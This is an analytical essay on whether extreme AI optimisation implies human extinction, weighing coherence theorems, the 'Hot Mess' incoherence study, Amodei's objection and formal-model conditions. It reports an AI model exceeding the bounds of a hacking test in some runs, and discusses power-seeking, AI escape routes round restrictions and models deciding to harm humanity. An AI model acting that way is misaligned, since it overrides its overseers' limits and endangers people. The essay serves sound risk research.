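### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Multiplying the premises' probabilities to find the chance that all of them are true is correct only if the premises are independent. Four independent premises at 80 percent each would give 41 percent. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 20 percent, if no two premises ever fail together, to 80 percent, if they all fail in the same circumstances.

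The premises are not independent. If people found a way to say exactly what they value, they could also state restrictions without loopholes, so the first and fourth premises would probably fail together. The last three premises also depend on what kind of system people build. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a powerful system will pursue a single goal without limit, and that each of these three premises is 90 percent likely to hold for such a system, independently of the others, but never holds for any other kind. Each premise then has a 27 percent chance of holding. Multiplying these chances as if the premises were independent gives about a 2 percent chance that all three hold, but the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22 percent.

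Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the argument look too strong. Someone who judges each premise while picturing a relentless maximiser may put all of them at 95 percent and forget to ask how likely such a system is. The sound method is to estimate each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and to treat the existence of such a system as a separate premise. The result is the probability that this argument succeeds, but the hypothesis could still be true for some other reason.

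### One fixed goal

The premises share the assumption that a powerful system pursues one fixed, outcome-based goal without limit. If the goal did not concern outcomes, the system would have no general reason to acquire resources. If the goal had a limit, the disruption it caused could stop before it killed everyone. If the goal were not fixed, people might be able to correct it.

Coherence arguments give one reason to expect such systems. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and three pence less, and the cycle can repeat. Capable agents should therefore get rid of cyclic preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions of this sort behaves as if it maximised the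 expected value of some utility function. A capable system should then behave like a maximiser, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that requiring an agent to maximise a utility function rules out almost nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly when it does, and 0 to all others. The robot is coherent but has no use for the Earth's resources.

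The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that agents can depart from maximising expected utility without ever being exploited. Suppose a woman has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and still has none if someone adds £10 to the week by the sea. She could swap the sea and £10 for the mountains, then the mountains for the sea alone, and end up £10 poorer. But she can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

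Shah and Thornley seem right about what the theorems prove. A coherent system avoids wasteful contradictions, but its goal doesn't have to concern outcomes or be insatiable. A system whose goal is 32 paperclips can be as coherent as one whose goal is as many as possible. Defenders of the argument have a stronger case when they rely on what developers are trying to build. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, pointed out that AI companies explicitly want models that stay on course through long tasks. This is a good reason to expect persistence, though a system can persist at many separate tasks without a single goal that unites them.

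Alex Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking are part of the case for the second premise, raised a different doubt in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. This shapes the system but need not make it want reward, just as a child praised for good manners need not grow up to want praise above all. If Turner is right, theorems about maximising a faulty reward do not directly describe trained systems. That would not make the systems safe, though. If the reward does not determine what a system wants, designers have even less control over its goal than the first premise suggests.

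Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but a model released with fixed parameters does not explicitly optimise such an objective. They call for research into when such models are safe. Their theorems therefore describe what would happen if something fully optimised the objectives that companies now use, and it remains an open question whether released models do so.

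### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have something like a single set of goals. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked whether one utility function could account for each model's answers. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, the chance that three preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, fell below 1 percent. When asked open questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

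These results count against the view that language models have no stable preferences. They are weaker evidence that models are the kind of maximiser the argument assumes, because a model could state consistent preferences in a questionnaire without working to satisfy them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the values a model appears to hold can shift with small changes in how researchers present the options.

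### Steady errors and scattered ones

Researchers can also look at how models fail. A system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a muddled one should fail in many directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

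The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, errors were more scattered when models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made less scattered errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, although this trend was noisy.

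Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. From all this, Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

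*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish this conclusion. In the main experiment, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, but models reason longer about harder questions. They acknowledge this, and they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more scattered, though about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences between questions, but a model may still reason for longer on a given attempt because it happens to be unsure.

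RobertM mainly objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. Under that technical definition, a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, while one with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth is extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. In the comments on the critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another author defended the main finding, arguing that a nearly perfect model whose rare errors point in different directions is less worrying than one whose errors all serve the same end.

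The measure also compares separate attempts, not the steps within one attempt. This matters for the accident of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking test in nine of 43 runs. If staying within the test counts as 0 and going beyond it as 1, the average is 0.21. The squared bias is then 0.044 and the variance 0.166, so the measure classes 79 percent of the error as incoherence. Yet within one run, the model could pursue an attack through many deliberate steps. A system that did this only one time in five would still be dangerous if it were powerful enough.

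The most important limitation for the argument about extinction is that the experiments mostly leave out bias from a wrong objective, which is what the first premise concerns. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objective was not meaningfully wrong. They divide bias into the part that comes from failing to learn the objective and the part that comes from the objective being wrong. As models improve, the researchers expect variance and the first part of the bias to shrink towards zero, and they worry that the second part would then dominate. Suppose a wrong objective contributes a constant 1 to the error, and the model has learned that objective perfectly. If variance falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.1, its share of the error falls from 80 percent to 50 percent and then to about 9 percent.

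A capable system could still be dangerous if its behaviour were incoherent. A commenter on RobertM's critique observed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, yet it is far more capable. Another pointed out that a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent one even if it was less coherent. But incoherence weakens the case for extinction. To fill a planet with machines, many copies of a system would have to keep working towards compatible ends for years, and copies with different goals might interfere with each other.

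### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticises the theoretical case for AI catastrophe. In the version he describes, a system trained on many different tasks learns that gaining power helps with all of them, then applies this lesson to the real world. Amodei thinks people who hold this view have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He writes that one of the argument's most important hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

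Amodei says experience with real models contradicts this. Models first pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas", from human writing. Later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a wholly new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out the method from the goal alone.

Readers of Amodei's *On the Adolescence of Technology* disagreed about whether he was attacking a straw man. His description roughly fits the argument by Kovarik and colleagues, except that they openly assume a system that optimises without limit. His objection therefore does not refute the hypothesis, but it gives a reason to doubt that the hypothesis describes the AI people are likely to build.

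Amodei also accepts a more moderate argument for concern, which is that training produces many strange behaviours, some of them will be persistent and focused, and some of those will be destructive. He suggests that a model might decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. He considers misalignment a real risk, but rejects the idea that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

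This moderate argument doesn't depend on a maximiser or instrumental convergence, but its conclusion is weaker because it gives no reason to think that virtually any goal would be lethal. Amodei also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they improve, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hägele and colleagues. Both could be right, because a model can get better at completing long tasks while its remaining failures become more scattered.

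### What a model would have to contain

Current systems can provide only weak evidence of what would happen under extreme optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people should not test the hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident it is false. They therefore looked at what a mathematical model would need.

They explain their method with a rocket. Alice believes her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob replies that it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. A model that tests Bob's argument could leave out much of the physics, but it would have to include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time. A drawing with a stationary Moon could not show whether Bob is right, however accurate it was otherwise.

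Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the reasons behind the four premises, which gives four conditions:

- **Concepts:** Things that matter to people, such as happiness, must not be basic parts of the model.
- **Dismantling:** The system must be able to change or take apart virtually anything in its environment.
- **Extinction:** Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In the video game *CoastRunners* a player can crash a boat, and one could imagine that the captain dies, but this is not enough.
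- **Escape:** The model must contain at least one of the ways round a restriction. The world might include other agents who respond flexibly, as human opponents do in the strategy game *Diplomacy*. The system might be able to copy itself, as patterns can in the cellular automaton *Game of Life*. Its restrictions might be part of the world it acts on. Or the world might work in ways its designers did not know about.

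They add that the model's makers must at least have tried to represent the real problem accurately. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of chess but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

The last condition is that people can solve the model, meaning that an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not. A model that fails only this condition could still be useful for experiments.

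Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve. A model that includes concepts that are hard to define must represent the world in detail. If the system can take that world apart, the model also needs rules for what happens to the pieces. Other agents must respond to everything the system does. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the whole argument will be too complex for anyone to solve, so the risk could be real but "invisible" to current scientific methods. They do not prove that the conditions are incompatible.

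Solvable models can also make the problem unrealistically easy. If their makers can list everything of value, they can write a goal that protects it. In the content-recommendation model, a system told to maximise the lowest of the four features would bring all of them to 5, where true utility reaches its maximum of 20. The same rule leads to the best state in Neth's world of happiness and beauty. The rule works because the list is complete and its features happen to be on comparable scales, but nobody has such a list for the real world.

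The table rates three formal models of imperfect goals against these conditions. The ratings were made independently of Kovarik and colleagues and of the models' makers.

| Condition | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) | Marklund and colleagues (2026) | Cross and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at accuracy | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Concepts are not basic | No: well-being is a variable | Partly: outcomes can be detailed records, but each has a value attached | Partly: one version describes only the positions of atoms, another starts from a list of valued features |
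| System can dismantle its world | Partly: it can lower features to free resources | Unclear: policies lead to outcomes by unspecified means | Partly: many states are possible, but the model omits how the system reaches them |
| Some outcomes represent extinction | No, only low value | No, only low value | No, only low value |
| Includes a way round restrictions | No | Partly: the designer sets the goal without knowing the environment | No |
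| Experts can solve it | Yes | Mostly: the theorems give bounds, not strategies | Yes, in the simple cases |

A more generous reader could change several of these ratings, for example by treating one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's features as the number of living people. But the pattern fits the conjecture, since people can solve or at least analyse all three models, and none of them contains everything in the argument. The models are still useful for studying single steps, such as whether optimising a goal that omits something valuable will sacrifice it. Kovarik and colleagues also hope that researchers can divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. However, the parts may not be independent. For example, how much a faulty definition matters depends on what the system can build.

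### Whether being untestable counts against it

The lack of a proof is strong evidence against the extinction hypothesis only if we would probably have a proof by now were the hypothesis true. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50 percent chance of being true, and thinks that even if it were, there would be only a 5 percent chance of having a rigorous proof by now. The lack of one should lower their confidence to about 49 percent. If they had instead thought there would be a 90 percent chance of a proof, their confidence should fall to about 9 percent. The conjecture of Kovarik and colleagues, if correct, is a reason to think the 5 percent figure is closer to the truth.

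By the same reasoning, supporters cannot count the lack of a refutation as evidence for the argument, because if nobody can build a model that tests the whole argument, nobody can build one that would expose a mistake in it. They also cannot treat the existing theorems as proof of the hypothesis while dismissing unwelcome models as too simple.

The weak version of the law is especially hard to refute by observation, because it predicts only what happens in the limit of extreme optimisation. If a system pursues its goal very hard and nobody dies, a defender can always answer that it did not pursue the goal hard enough. The hypothesis could still be true, but it is nearly useless for predicting what any particular system will do. A quantitative version that specified how much optimisation is dangerous for a given goal would be easier to refute and much more useful.

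Science can sometimes assess a claim about extinction even when nobody can safely test it by experiment. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They knew enough about how hot gas loses energy to calculate that the reaction would die out. Nobody has comparable equations for how a trained system's goals change as it becomes more capable.

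Several of the argument's assumptions can be tested safely. Researchers could repeat the work on scattered errors with objectives deliberately made slightly wrong, and see whether the errors become more consistent as models improve. They could give agents goals that a fixed amount of work fully satisfies, and check whether the agents stop. They could also measure whether a preference for leaving people alone survives further training on unrelated tasks. These experiments would not establish what happens under extreme optimisation. But if the errors stayed scattered, the agents stopped and the preference survived, it would seem less likely that the systems people are building pursue a single goal without limit.
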